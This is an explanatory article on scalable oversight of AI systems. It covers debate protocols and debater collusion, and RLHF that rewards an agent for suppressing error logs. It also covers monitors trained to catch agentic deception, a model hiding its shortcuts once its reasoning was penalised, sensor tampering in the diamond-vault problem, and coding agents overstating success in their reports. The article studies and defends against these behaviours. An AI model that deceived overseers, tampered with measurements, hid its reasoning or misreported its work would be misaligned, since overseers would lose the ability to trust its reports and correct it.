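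Bob needs to know how the conclusion depends on the false parts, but not which parts they are. He may have to repeat the debate many times. With *d* levels of splitting, one debate catches a lie with probability at least 1/*ρ^d*. If *ρ* is 4 and there are five levels, that is 1 in 1,024, so about 3,000 debates, each ending in one human judgement, give a 95 per cent chance of catching it. If each claim had 99 parts, checking everything would take 9.5 billion judgements.

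Li and colleagues also proved that no method that learns about human judgement only by asking people questions can do much better. The newer methods therefore help with conclusions that rest on a broad body of evidence, but not with arguments that a single error would invalidate, such as an argument that a large program has no security holes.

| Version of debate | Computing power of the honest side | Main restriction |
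|---|---|---|
| Original (2018) | unlimited | real computers can't play perfectly |
| Doubly-efficient (2023) | about enough to do the computation once | Alice must write out the whole argument |
| Prover-estimator (2025) | Bob needs somewhat more than Alice | the argument must be stable |
| Random choice of parts (2026) | Alice must be able to answer every part, but Bob needn't | the argument must be stable |

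### Debates about a story the judge cannot read

In a small experiment in the original proposal, Irving and colleagues showed two programs an image of a handwritten digit and had them argue for different digits. The judge, an image classifier, saw only a few pixels, which the programs took turns revealing. They could choose which pixels to show but couldn't fake them. The judge identified the digit correctly 59 per cent of the time from six random pixels and 89 per cent of the time from six pixels chosen in a debate. With four pixels, accuracy rose from 48 to 85 per cent.

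The liar had to name its false digit at the start. Without this rule, it could change its answer during the debate, and the judge's accuracy with four pixels fell to 60 per cent.

#### Verified quotations

Later experiments used a story instead of an image, and quotations instead of pixels. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard reading-comprehension questions from a collection called QuALITY. The stories were science fiction and averaged about 27,700 characters. Two debaters read the story and argued for different answers, one right and one wrong. The judge never saw the story. Each debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotations that the software marked as genuine.

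The quotations are the trusted signal. The debaters choose them but can't alter them, while everything else they write may be false. For comparison, some judges heard from a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time and could write and quote twice as much per turn as a debater.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar experiment with language models as debaters. The debates lasted three rounds, and software marked each quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly.

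| Study | Debaters or adviser | Judge | Correct after a debate | Correct with one adviser | Correct without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | people | people | 84% | 74% | about 50% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | people | 78% | 80% | about 50% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | people | 88% | 78% | 60% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | language model | 76% | 54% | 48% |

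In the 2023 study, debates between people revealed only 3.5 per cent of the story on average, or fewer than 1,000 characters. Human advisers working alone revealed 5.8 per cent, but their judges did worse. Since the debate judges saw less of the text, the opponent must have helped by making the evidence more relevant or the claims easier to trust.

Skilled liars did more harm when they had no opponent. Human advisers who argued for the wrong answer fooled their judges 40 per cent of the time, and GPT-4 only 13 per cent. This helps explain why debate was no better than a single adviser in the GPT-4 version. Khan and colleagues found that making their models more persuasive improved judges' accuracy in debates but reduced it with a single adviser.

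#### If the judge can see everything

These experiments test judges who know less than the debaters, but an overseer may also be worse at reasoning. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, added tasks in mathematics, coding, logic and images, with weaker models as judges. Debate beat a single adviser on every task when they assigned the adviser's side at random. However, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) notes that when the judge had all the material, debate was not significantly better than asking the weak model the question directly. It also reports that training debaters on the QuALITY questions raised judges' accuracy by only about 4 per cent.

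*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) makes the same criticism of debate research in general. Most of the good results come from experiments that withhold the reference material from the judge, and the paper calls this an artificial barrier. Those experiments are still the relevant ones for an overseer who really sees only a small part of the truth.

Later results are mixed. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025) developed debating strategies through hidden-story debates and concluded that selecting for persuasive ones helps models generalise. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) concluded that debate helps a weaker model judge a stronger one on tasks with checkable answers. But *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) found that only human judges learned from a debate to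 correct their mistakes. This matters for cost, since developers would like weaker models to do most of the judging.

### How a genuine quotation can mislead

Verifying a quotation shows that its words appear in the story, but not that they represent the story fairly. Suppose the question is whether the captain trusts the engineer. A debater could quote the captain saying "I'd never let him near the engine" in chapter one and leave out the apology in chapter six. The quotation is genuine, but a judge who has read nothing else cannot know it is out of date.

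An opponent can correct this by quoting the apology, but a judge with a single adviser has to guess that something is missing and ask for it. In the study by Michael and colleagues, 52 per cent of the wrong verdicts with a single human adviser involved key evidence that the judge couldn't get from a dishonest adviser. In 46 per cent of the wrong verdicts after debates between people, the honest debater had failed to use important evidence. Khan and colleagues also found that the most common cause of error in debates was a weak case for the right answer, usually because of poorly chosen quotations.

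Short extracts are also bad at showing that something is absent. In the handwriting experiment, the debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, and most successful lies claimed that the digit was an 8 or a 9. An honest debater could have disproved an 8 by showing a blank spot where an 8 would have ink, but the rules didn't allow it. Similarly, no short quotation can prove that the captain never apologises. The judge has to rely on the opponent's silence, reasoning that an opponent who knew of an apology would have quoted it.

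Without verified quotations, a liar could invent a whole alternative story, and the judge couldn't tell which version was real. Irving and colleagues made the same point in 2018 with the example of a coin toss. Two debaters can't usefully argue about whether a coin landed heads if the judge never sees the coin.

Selection can do harm even if the judge reaches the right verdict. In doubly-efficient debate, the judge accepts any stated probability that is close enough to the truth. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, show mathematically that a debater can shift many estimates slightly within this margin to convey information about something outside the debate, without hurting its chance of winning. Each shift reveals very little, but the total can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. For instance, a reviewer of caffeine research could reach the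 right conclusion about caffeine while subtly making one laboratory's work look unreliable. Holland and colleagues suggest testing for small discrepancies that persist across rounds, which would make such manipulation harder but give the judge more work.

### If the two reporters cooperate

All these methods assume that at least one reporter wants to expose the other's lies. If the rival in the ledger example has a secret agreement with the agency, the rival can accept the false total, or reject a correct midpoint and lead the client to a harmless payment. In either case, the client sees an ordinary debate that the agency wins.

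Zero-sum rewards are meant to prevent collusion, since within the game two debaters can't both gain from a joint lie. Irving and colleagues warn against rewarding both debaters for appearing honest, because they could then agree on a consistent set of lies. They also point out that a model able to hack the debate software could change the rules so that both sides win.

A lie may also be worth something outside the game. Suppose inflating the total earns the agency $100,000, and the client pays the rival $20,000 for exposing a false figure. The agency can offer the rival $50,000 to keep quiet, which leaves both better off. The client could raise the reward, but if it pays the reward itself, the two agencies might stage lies for the rival to expose and split the money.

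AI debaters may be copies of the same model. Irving and colleagues favour this because it makes the two sides equally strong, whereas a much stronger debater could tell lies that its opponent couldn't refute. But copies may also share any unwanted aims picked up in training, and so might cooperate without a bribe.

Some methods with two reporters require them to be kept apart but don't require their interests to conflict. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to check a proof that a logical formula has no solution. Such a proof can be exponentially longer than the formula, but the checker's work grows only in proportion to the formula's length, apart from a small term that depends on the length of the proof. The checker questions two provers who can't communicate. The guarantee holds even if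 the provers planned their lies together beforehand, as long as neither learns what the checker asks the other. In debate, by contrast, each side can usually read everything the other writes, but the guarantee fails if they plan together to deceive the judge.

Czerner and colleagues note that the checker can't verify that the two provers are independent, and conclude that such protocols are unsuitable where security is needed, for example against deliberate attackers. An overseer that runs the AI models itself can do better by questioning a fresh copy that hasn't seen the earlier messages. This stops the copies from exchanging messages, but they may still have the same aims.

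Random checks of undisputed payments would rarely expose a single false row that both agencies are hiding. Planting a false figure now and then would show whether the rival agency still objects to errors, unless it can recognise the planted figures.

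## Training against a partial view, and tampering with the sensors

Every check so far assumes that the trusted signal depends on the truth in the way the overseer thinks it does. With AI systems, this assumption can fail in two ways. Developers often train a model on ratings from people who see only part of what it did, so training can favour behaviour that merely makes the visible part look good. A capable system might also tamper with a sensor, for example so that a camera keeps showing a diamond after somebody has stolen it.

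### How a hidden error can earn a better rating

In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people compare pairs of a model's attempts at a task, and developers train the model towards the kind people prefer. Lang and colleagues worked out what this training favours when people see only part of each attempt.

In their model, each possible course of events has a *return*, its true value to the human. The human sees only an observation, such as a log file, and has to guess the rest. The *belief matrix* **B** records these guesses, with a row for each possible observation and a column for each possible course of events. Each entry is the probability the human gives to those events after seeing that observation. Multiplying **B** by the list of true returns, *G*, gives the return the human expects for each observation. The human tends to prefer the attempt with the higher expected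 return, and does so more reliably when the difference is larger. Given enough comparisons, RLHF therefore selects the behaviour with the highest *apparent* return, even if another behaviour has a higher true return.

In one of their examples, an AI agent installs graphics drivers and can then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The drivers are worth 1 point and a working copy of CUDA is worth 10 more. A failed attempt costs 5 points. The agent can suppress error messages, and if it does so to hide a failure, the human loses another point. The human reads only the log. If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the human thinks the agent is equally likely to have stopped after the drivers or hidden a failure.

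| What happened after the drivers | What the log shows about CUDA | True return | Apparent return |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stopped | nothing | 1 | −2 |
| CUDA installed successfully | success | 11 | 11 |
| CUDA failed, with normal logging | an error | −4 | −4 |
| CUDA failed, with errors suppressed | nothing | −5 | −2 |

The apparent return of −2 is the average of 1 and −5. If an attempt succeeds half the time, the agent's three options compare as follows:

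| Behaviour | True average | Apparent average |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA with normal logging | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA with errors suppressed | 3 | 4.5 |

Normal logging is best, but suppressing errors looks best, and Lang and colleagues' simulated training always selected it.

Training would no longer favour hiding errors if the human believed there was more than a 5/6 chance (83 per cent) that a log with nothing about CUDA concealed a failure. But that much suspicion can lead the agent to make an attempt that will probably fail, just to show that it isn't hiding anything. Suppose the human's suspicion is 90 per cent and an attempt succeeds only one time in ten. The agent should stop after the drivers, for a true return of 1, but the human would suspect a hidden failure and estimate the return at −4.4. An openly logged attempt averages −2.5, so training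 selects that. When the chance of success is above zero but below one third, no level of suspicion makes training select the right behaviour, because hiding errors always looks better than stopping.

### Why training produces at least one of these distortions

Lang and colleagues define the two problems by comparing the behaviour that training selects with the truly best behaviour. The *overestimation error* is the amount by which the apparent return exceeds the true return, or zero if it doesn't, and the *underestimation error* is the reverse. Both are averages over all the outcomes the behaviour can produce.

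- *Deceptive inflation* means that the selected behaviour has a higher overestimation error and a higher apparent return.
- *Overjustification* means that it has a lower underestimation error but also a lower true return. The agent gives the human a more accurate picture, at a cost that outweighs the benefit.

They prove that at least one of these must occur if training selects a suboptimal behaviour over a truly best one that appears worse. The proof assumes that the same events always produce the same observation. The apparent return minus the true return equals the overestimation error minus the underestimation error. The selected behaviour has a higher apparent return and a lower true return than the best behaviour, so this difference is larger for it. It must therefore have a higher overestimation error or a lower underestimation error than the best behaviour. In the first CUDA example,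 the overestimation error rises from 0 to 1.5, and in the second, the underestimation error falls from 5.4 to 0.

This can happen without the agent intending to deceive anyone. The agent tries many behaviours during training, which reinforces those that people rate highly. The theorem also covers direct preference optimisation, a common alternative to RLHF that trains on the same kind of comparisons.

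The problem would disappear if the human knew exactly how the agent behaved and reasoned perfectly about it. They would know that the agent always suppresses errors, and would treat a log that doesn't mention CUDA as a sign of failure. But training keeps changing the agent's behaviour, so the human would have to keep updating their expectations.

### What feedback cannot settle

Developers might try to correct for what people can't see. If they know the belief matrix exactly and have unlimited comparisons, they can work out **B***G*, apart from a constant that doesn't affect the choice of behaviour. But different lists of true returns may give the same **B***G*. Lang and colleagues call what remains undetermined the *ambiguity*. It is the set of changes to *G* that **B** turns into zero and that some assignment of rewards to individual states could produce. Such a change has no effect on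 what people report, just as some errors on a power grid leave every secured meter unchanged.

The CUDA example contains an ambiguity of this kind. A successful installation is worth 11 points and leaves the same log whether or not the agent suppressed errors. If the human thinks the two cases are equally likely, the feedback determines only that their average value is 11. The feedback would be the same if success were worth 1 point with normal logging and 21 with errors suppressed. With these values and a 50 per cent chance of success, suppressing errors would average 8 points and normal logging −1.5, so a correction that produced them would still teach the agent to hide errors.

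Lang and colleagues simulated the correction in four cases where ordinary RLHF chose badly. It led to the right choice in three, although they attribute one of these to luck because some ambiguity remained. It failed in the fourth, the hidden-error example with a 50 per cent chance of success.

With real people, developers would have to estimate the belief matrix, which differs from person to person. Small errors in the estimate cause only small errors in the inferred returns, provided there is no ambiguity. People also don't form beliefs about every detail of a computer system, so Lang and colleagues suggest modelling only people's expectations about features that affect the return. Where ambiguity remains, the human needs to see more. Lang and colleagues mention one option, which is to combine a few laborious evaluations of everything the agent did with many easier evaluations of the visible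 part.

### Training a monitor to find the deception

*Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a second AI model, the *monitor*, to look at more than the result of an agent's task. The agent earns a reward for the result, and the monitor then reads the full record of what the agent did. The monitor either accuses the agent of a specific deception or reports that it found none. A third model, the *verifier*, judges any accusation and doesn't change during training. If the verifier upholds the accusation, the agent loses points. The monitor gains *c* points for a correct accusation, gets nothing for correctly reporting no deception, and loses *c* points otherwise.

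Li and colleagues prove that the agent is honest and the monitor is accurate in any equilibrium of this game if the verifier is perfect, one of the best ways to do the task is honest, and the expected penalty for deception is larger than the gain. The result still holds if the verifier makes mistakes, as long as its average score for any accusation is off by less than *c*/2 and the penalties remain large enough. Correct outputs from the monitor score at least *c* points higher than incorrect ones, so errors of this size can't make an incorrect output score higher.

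They tested the method on small language models with 4 to 8 billion weights. In one task, the agent answered questions by searching and had access to a forbidden tool that gave the correct answers. In another, it shopped online and had two restricted tools that made shopping easier. Every method except training on the task reward alone started from agents that had already learned to deceive. These are the results for the largest agent:

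| Training method | Answered correctly without the forbidden tool | Used the forbidden tool | Shopped successfully without the restricted tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for the result only | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Fixed monitor that gives a verdict | 35% | 37% | 77% |
| Fixed monitor that cites evidence | 38% | 25% | 81% |
| Monitor trained alongside the agent | 47% | 0% | 86% |
| Weaker monitor, also trained | 48% | 0% | 85% |

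Fixed monitors worked at first, but some agents found forms of deception that the monitors missed, and training then reinforced that deception. On the search task, a 4-billion-parameter agent under either fixed monitor still used the forbidden tool at least 97 per cent of the time.

The verifier's design also mattered. The monitor had to quote its evidence, and simple software rejected any quotation that didn't appear in the record, as in debate experiments with verified quotations. Without this software, the verifier accepted about half of the monitor's false claims, and the agent went back to using the forbidden tool almost every time. If false accusations succeed that often, an honest agent may be punished too, which would give it less reason to stay honest.

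In a third task, the agent played a professional who had made a mistake or had a hidden aim, and a user asked about it. With a trained monitor, agents deceived the user in 6 to 9 per cent of cases, but the rates varied widely. Another language model judged these conversations and agreed with people in 93 per cent of a sample of 480.

These results are encouraging when a complete, accurate record exists but people have no time to read it. The method can't recover information the record never contained. The experiments also used known shortcuts that were easy to count, and larger agents may have more complex ways to cheat.

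### A penalty that fell on written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text isn't strictly a trusted signal, because the model produces it, but it can reveal a lot as long as training doesn't reward the model for making it look good.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which Google accidentally broke this condition. A penalty for taking shortcuts, meaning ways of scoring well without doing the task properly, also applied to what the model wrote in its reasoning. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) gives the full figures in a passage quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

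During training, terms associated with shortcuts became 61 per cent less common in the reasoning. However, signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26 per cent more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model did not mention rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

If those signs track the true number of shortcuts, every 100 shortcuts at the start became about 126 by the end, and the number of silent ones quadrupled, from about 11 to about 46. An overseer who only counted suspicious words would have thought the problem had shrunk by more than half.

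The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. But in a comparable run after Google hid the reasoning, the same terms stayed about as common throughout, which suggests that the penalty caused the drop. Dragan and Popa cite the episode as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

The same problem affects measurements of progress. *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (Cawley, 2026) reports a finding that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Evaluators can establish such a trend only by looking at what models do, because admissions of cheating can become rarer while cheating becomes more common. Li and colleagues do this in their search and shopping experiments, where they count every use of a forbidden tool.

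### The diamond and the camera

The installation log in the CUDA example was incomplete, but the agent couldn't make it show a success that never happened. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report for the AI safety research group Alignment Research Center, describes a case where even this protection fails. The example is an imaginary vault that contains a diamond.

An AI system controls the vault's many moving parts. Part of the system, the *predictor*, takes a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show afterwards. People judge whether the predicted video looks good, and the system searches for actions whose predicted videos they would approve. Many of these sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. If both lead to the same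 video, people will approve both.

However, to predict the video correctly, the predictor must somehow account for the tampering. The system therefore contains the information people need, and Christiano and colleagues ask how to get it out. The obvious approach is to add a part that answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" and train it on simple cases where people know the right answer.

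This training could produce either of two answerers. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has worked out into terms that people understand. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would conclude from the video and gives that as its answer. Only the direct translator would reveal tampering that a person couldn't see. If people never make mistakes, both answer every training question correctly. If people get ten of 10,000 training answers wrong, the human simulator copies the mistakes and gets a perfect score, while the direct translator is marked wrong on those ten.

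### Keeping some sensors hidden

An overseer could install a second, hidden set of sensors and never ask the AI to predict them. If the known cameras show a diamond but a hidden one shows an empty stand, something is wrong. People could also check the hidden readings before answering the training questions, which would make their answers more accurate.

Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how hiding some sensors from the AI could fail. The human simulator might learn to predict every sensor, including the hidden ones, and give the answer a person would reach after seeing them all. This may be only slightly harder than predicting one camera. The AI might notice the extra sensors or guess their positions from the overseer's past behaviour, and an approximate guess could be enough. A secret fingerprint is safer in this respect because it relies on a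 random number, which is not a physical object in the vault that the AI could notice.

Another proposal is to train a model to predict any sensor's reading from a description of the sensor, so that people can ask about thousands of sensors that nobody has built. But every sensor in the training data existed, so if the model can distinguish real sensors from hypothetical ones, its predictions for the hypothetical ones may be meaningless. And if the AI would have found a hypothetical sensor and falsified its reading, the falsified reading is arguably the correct prediction.

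The overseer could also run experiments afterwards, perhaps with help from another AI. These experiments would need instruments that still worked, and an experiment designed by an AI could itself do the tampering. The overseer could treat a vault as suspicious if a short series of actions could expose a problem in it, but this rule could make the worst cases look the safest. The Alignment Research Center gives an example where tampering that takes 10*N* + 100 steps can be undone in *N* steps. After 2,100 steps of tampering, exposing it would take 200 steps. In an untouched vault, an AI could create false evidence of tampering in little more than 100 steps, so that vault would look more suspicious.

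A last proposal relies on the similarity between tampering that people can see and tampering that they can't. If both begin with the same steps, people could learn to recognise those steps. But some covert tampering might work only as an exact sequence of steps, with no visible version that resembles it.

The Alignment Research Center says only that these failures are possible and doesn't estimate how likely they are. Because of these failures, the proposals can't be guaranteed to work against every conceivable AI, but hidden sensors may still be useful to an overseer against the systems it actually has.

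### Benchmarks for detecting tampering

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger, Greenblatt and colleagues, 2023) turned the vault problem into something researchers could test. Each example in its datasets has a text, several yes/no measurements and a true answer. In a *trusted* set of easy examples, the measurements always match the truth. In a harder *untrusted* set, some examples have all positive measurements even though the true answer is no. The task is to tell these *fake positives* from real ones without seeing any true answers for the untrusted set during training.

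The score is the probability that a random real positive gets a higher rating than a random fake one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Roger and colleagues first trained models to predict whether all the measurements would be positive, with a similar score for accuracy, and then used several methods to look for signs of tampering inside the models.

| Dataset | What the detector must judge | Score for predicting the measurements | Detection of fake positives |
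|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond in a vault | whether a short program leaves a diamond in a list | 0.93 | four methods beat the simple ones |
| Generated stories | whether a fictional AI really makes its target profit | 0.91 | three methods beat the simple ones, but none came close to the ceiling |
| Text properties | whether a text meets a certain condition | 0.75 | two methods beat the simple ones |
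| Function correctness | whether a program that passes its tests is correct | 0.80 | the simple methods did best |

The ceiling is the performance of a detector trained on the true answers. In the stories, the measurements are what an auditor finds on the bank's website, in a phone call to the bank and in the transaction records. GPT-4 supplied both these findings and the "true" answers, so some of the answers may be wrong. Some detectors trained on the trusted stories did worse than chance on the untrusted ones, rating the fakes above the real successes.

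The best method for the stories relied on disagreements between measurements. If the website shows the profit but the bank's staff deny it, somebody may have tried to tamper with the measurements and only partly succeeded. Roger and colleagues trained a detector on such inconsistent examples, then applied it to examples where every measurement was positive. This works only if partly failed tampering resembles fully successful tampering. Their text and programming datasets contain no strong evidence of failed tampering, which makes them less realistic.

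The models in these tests had between 350 million and 7 billion weights, so the results are now mainly of historical interest. Roger and colleagues also wrote the discrepancies into the data themselves instead of training an AI to tamper. In the 2026 experiments by Li and colleagues, the agents learned through training to deceive and could adapt to the monitor. But they broke rules and misled users without falsifying the record that the monitor read, so those experiments don't test the vault problem itself.

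### Can many cheap sensors make tampering too difficult?

Installing more sensors of different kinds might make tampering harder. A fake diamond may fool a camera, but it must also have the right weight and hardness, and all the readings have to agree. Suppose an AI has a 90 per cent chance of convincingly falsifying each sensor, independently of the others. Its chance of falsifying all of them would be about 12 per cent with 20 sensors and 0.5 per cent with 50. Failed attempts would also give the overseer examples of tampering to study.

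The calculation assumes that the sensors are independent. If every sensor stores its readings on the same computer and the AI has a 5 per cent chance of gaining control of that computer, extra sensors can't reduce the risk below 5 per cent. The same replica may fool ten identical cameras. An AI that can predict one sensor's readings may also easily work out what the others should show, so the protection has to come from the difficulty of changing all their readings.

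More sensors also produce more false alarms, just as more spot checks turn up more honest mistakes. If the overseer avoids most of these alarms by tolerating up to three wrong readings out of 100, an AI can escape notice by tampering with only 97 of the 100 sensors.

Christiano and colleagues object that this approach at best happens to work for particular systems, and that it may fail against a sufficiently sophisticated AI. They also consider it dangerous to need ever more sensors to protect a diamond from the system meant to guard it. Both objections are reasonable, but an overseer who has to protect something today has no alternative that is proven to work in the worst case.

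How the overseer uses the readings matters as much as how many it has. If developers penalise an AI whenever two sensors disagree, training will favour anything that makes the sensors agree, including better tampering. The overseer can reduce this risk by keeping some sensors out of training and using them only to decide whether to investigate. Those sensors should also have their own power supply, software and storage, which may improve security more than adding a dozen cameras connected to the same computer.

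## AI agents' work reports checked against independent records

Coding agents' reports are easier to check than most because software work leaves detailed traces. A separate program can record each file edit and command, and an overseer can compare this record with the agent's final report. Unlike a 20-bit signal, the record is usually much longer than the report, so the overseer is limited by the time available to read it.

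### How often reports misdescribe the work

Yang and colleagues measured how often such reports are wrong. They drew 500 sessions at random from SWE-chat and took one complete report from each session that had one. After removing 32 texts that were out of scope or too unclear to classify, they had 435 reports. One author compared the claims in each report with the preceding conversation and tool records, and another checked the labels.

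A claim counted as faithful only if the records supported it in full, including its scope and conditions. It counted as unfaithful if the records contradicted it or if it clearly went beyond what they established. A missing test alone did not make a claim unfaithful, and claims that couldn't be settled from the records stayed unresolved. Some "unfaithful" claims may therefore have been true, but the agent had no good grounds for making them.

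Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24 per cent) contained at least one unfaithful claim. Of those, 62 contained one, 43 contained two and 57 contained three or more.

The figure is the rate for these reports, not for coding agents in general. SWE-chat's developers are a self-selected group, and sessions whose results they abandoned may have left no logs. A report from a session with many reports was also less likely to be sampled than the only report from a short session. The true share in the sample could be higher than 37 per cent, because some of the unresolved claims may have been unfaithful too. The labels don't show whether an agent meant to deceive, since an agent that misreads a tool's output can write the same false sentence.

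### What the false claims are about

To classify false claims, Yang and colleagues used a separate collection of disputes. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had compiled it for *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, using a language model to search 20,574 sessions for points where a developer objected to something the agent had done. They found 16,118 such episodes, of which 22.58 per cent involved inaccurate reporting. That share grew between February 2025 and April 2026, although such episodes became less frequent overall.

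Yang and colleagues kept disputes in which the agent admitted or corrected the error, and were able to classify 339 claims:

| Category | Share of claims | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated success | 69.3% | The agent reported "Done" after sending its changes to the wrong repository |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | It reported 14 pending tasks when there were 10 |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | It blamed silent audio on one component without ruling out the others |
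| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | It reported a new version "deployed and healthy" when the health check covered the old one |

The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because some claims fall into two categories. They cover only errors that a user noticed and an agent conceded. A user who still sees a bug will quickly notice that "fixed" was wrong, but may never discover that the agent misidentified the bug's cause. Overstated success may therefore make up less than 69.3 per cent of all unfaithful claims.

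Many of the false claims accompanied real work. Before reporting "Done", the agent in the first example had merged the changes, passed 225 tests and uploaded the result. But the pull request (a proposed change awaiting review) drew on a different copy of the repository, so it did not include the work. Sorting out a disputed claim took an average of 4.3 further user messages and almost 13 minutes of recorded agent time.

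When agents misreport, they tend to make the result look better. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents and compared the builders' closing reports with the records. In all nine reports with unsupported claims, the agent said the work was complete. None of the 21 reports in which the agent admitted failure or partial completion conflicted with the records. The numbers are small, but they suggest that an overseer with little time should check claims of success before admissions of failure.

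Agents may also make fewer false claims of success when someone else can check the result. In *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, Advani (2026) compared customer-service agents' claims with the databases the agents were supposed to update. Agents claimed success in 45 to 48 per cent of the airline and retail tasks they failed, but in only 3 per cent of failed telephone-support tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. The tasks differed in other ways too, so the customer's check may not explain the whole difference.

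### Using a language model to compare claims with the record

Yang and colleagues also built a detector that reads the full record. It is a language model, GPT-6 Astra, with instructions based on the four categories, and it splits a report into claims and compares each with the earlier records. As a baseline, they gave the same model the same material and asked only whether it could find any unfaithful claims.

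The detector found 87 per cent of the unfaithful claims, compared with 60 per cent for the baseline. Of the claims the detector flagged, 91 per cent were unfaithful, compared with 79 per cent for the baseline. The detector's *macro-F1*, a score that combines both kinds of error and gives equal weight to faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.06 per cent, compared with 80.42 per cent for the baseline.

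Whether some of the detector's errors count as errors depends on how much proof a claim needs. In one report, the agent said that installing some packages had created a particular file. The file hadn't existed before, the installation succeeded, and that command normally creates it. The annotators accepted this as enough support, but the detector flagged the claim because nobody had looked for the file afterwards. The same team devised the categories, the labels and the detector, so the labels and the detector may share mistakes that don't show up in the score.

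Asking a model for one verdict on a whole session works much less well. Advani asked five language models to read transcripts and judge whether the agent had succeeded. Given one false success and one real one, the best setup rated the false one more suspicious 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The judges tended to treat confident closing language as evidence that the work was complete. A simple classifier based on the words in the transcript scored 83 per cent, but an agent trained against such a classifier could learn to change its wording without becoming more honest.

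### What reports leave out

A report can mislead its reader even if every sentence is true. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this in *What Coding Agents Leave Unsaid*, using 4,799 questions about the state of the work in 37 coding tasks. A model that read the full record answered 92.7 per cent of them correctly, but one that read only the agent's reports answered 52.0 per cent correctly. Even at the end of successful repairs, the gap was 34.8 percentage points.

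In one task, the agent found that changing a password could, in some configurations, cause a server error on the user's other devices, but it didn't explain this in its progress reports. Agents answered 93.6 per cent of direct questions correctly, so they could usually supply the missing facts when asked, but a supervisor is unlikely to ask about a problem they have never heard of.

*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared the plans, logs and reports of agents in the SWE-chat collection. On average, a report referred to only 9.4 per cent of the logged actions. Some omission is unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and the typical report only four claims.

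They also tested whether reports more closely matched the agent's plan or the log of its actions. They translated the report, plan and log into sequences of six types of action, such as reading, writing and running commands. They calculated how much of the report's sequence appeared, in the same order, in each of the other two. Reports didn't usually resemble the plan more than the log. But the further an agent departed from its plan, the more its report resembled the plan, with a rank correlation of 0.55 across 2,327 sessions. A supervisor who compares a report only with the plan may therefore feel most reassured when the agent has departed furthest from that plan.

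Their pipeline also labelled 35.3 per cent of claims as unsupported by the log. This does not confirm Yang and colleagues' 37.24 per cent, partly because that figure counts reports rather than claims. The language model that judged many of the claims also agreed with human labels on only 55 of 99 claims in a test, and its errors usually favoured the agent. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich therefore draw no conclusions from the 35.3 per cent figure.

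An overseer that penalises false claims but not omissions gives an agent a reason to report less. Yang and colleagues suggest testing evaluators with three reports of the same work: one overstated, one accurate and one overly hedged. The evaluator should give the work the same mark each time but rate the accurate report highest.

### Who writes the record

All these comparisons assume that the record is right. In most systems, the *harness* writes the record. This is the program that runs the agent, passing messages to and from the language model and carrying out its tool calls. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness.

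Records can be incomplete even when no one intends to deceive. SWE-agent, a widely used harness, accepts only one tool call per reply. If the model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and requests a single call, but saves neither the reply nor the rejection. In one set of 28 runs, 19 records lacked tool calls that the model had made and showed no sign of a gap.

In a *hash chain*, each entry includes a hash of the one before, so anyone who later changes an entry breaks the chain. But the chain can't detect an entry that was false when it was written. Dai and colleagues made a harness write false records in 28 runs, leaving out a reply in 14 and inventing a sentence in the other 14. The hash chain verified in all 28, because the harness had computed the hashes from the false text.

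#### Readers who cannot spot the changes

The main experiment used five harnesses and fourteen software tasks, with two runs of each combination. Three language models and panels of people read the records and named the fault the agent had tried to fix. They also looked for alterations in copies of 115 records, each with one passage removed, changed or added. To keep the changes hard to spot, Dai and colleagues used only types of alteration that a strong model couldn't identify even when it saw both versions.

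| Reader | Named the fault | Flagged altered records | Flagged clean records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91% | 49% | 5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 74% | 85% | 42% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 81% | 49% | 20% |
| Human panel | 11 of 14 tasks | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most alterations, but it also flagged two in five clean records. At these rates, if 100 of 1,000 records were altered, Claude would flag 94 records, 49 of them altered. Gemini would flag 463, but only 85 of them would be altered, so an auditor would spend most of the follow-up work on clean records.

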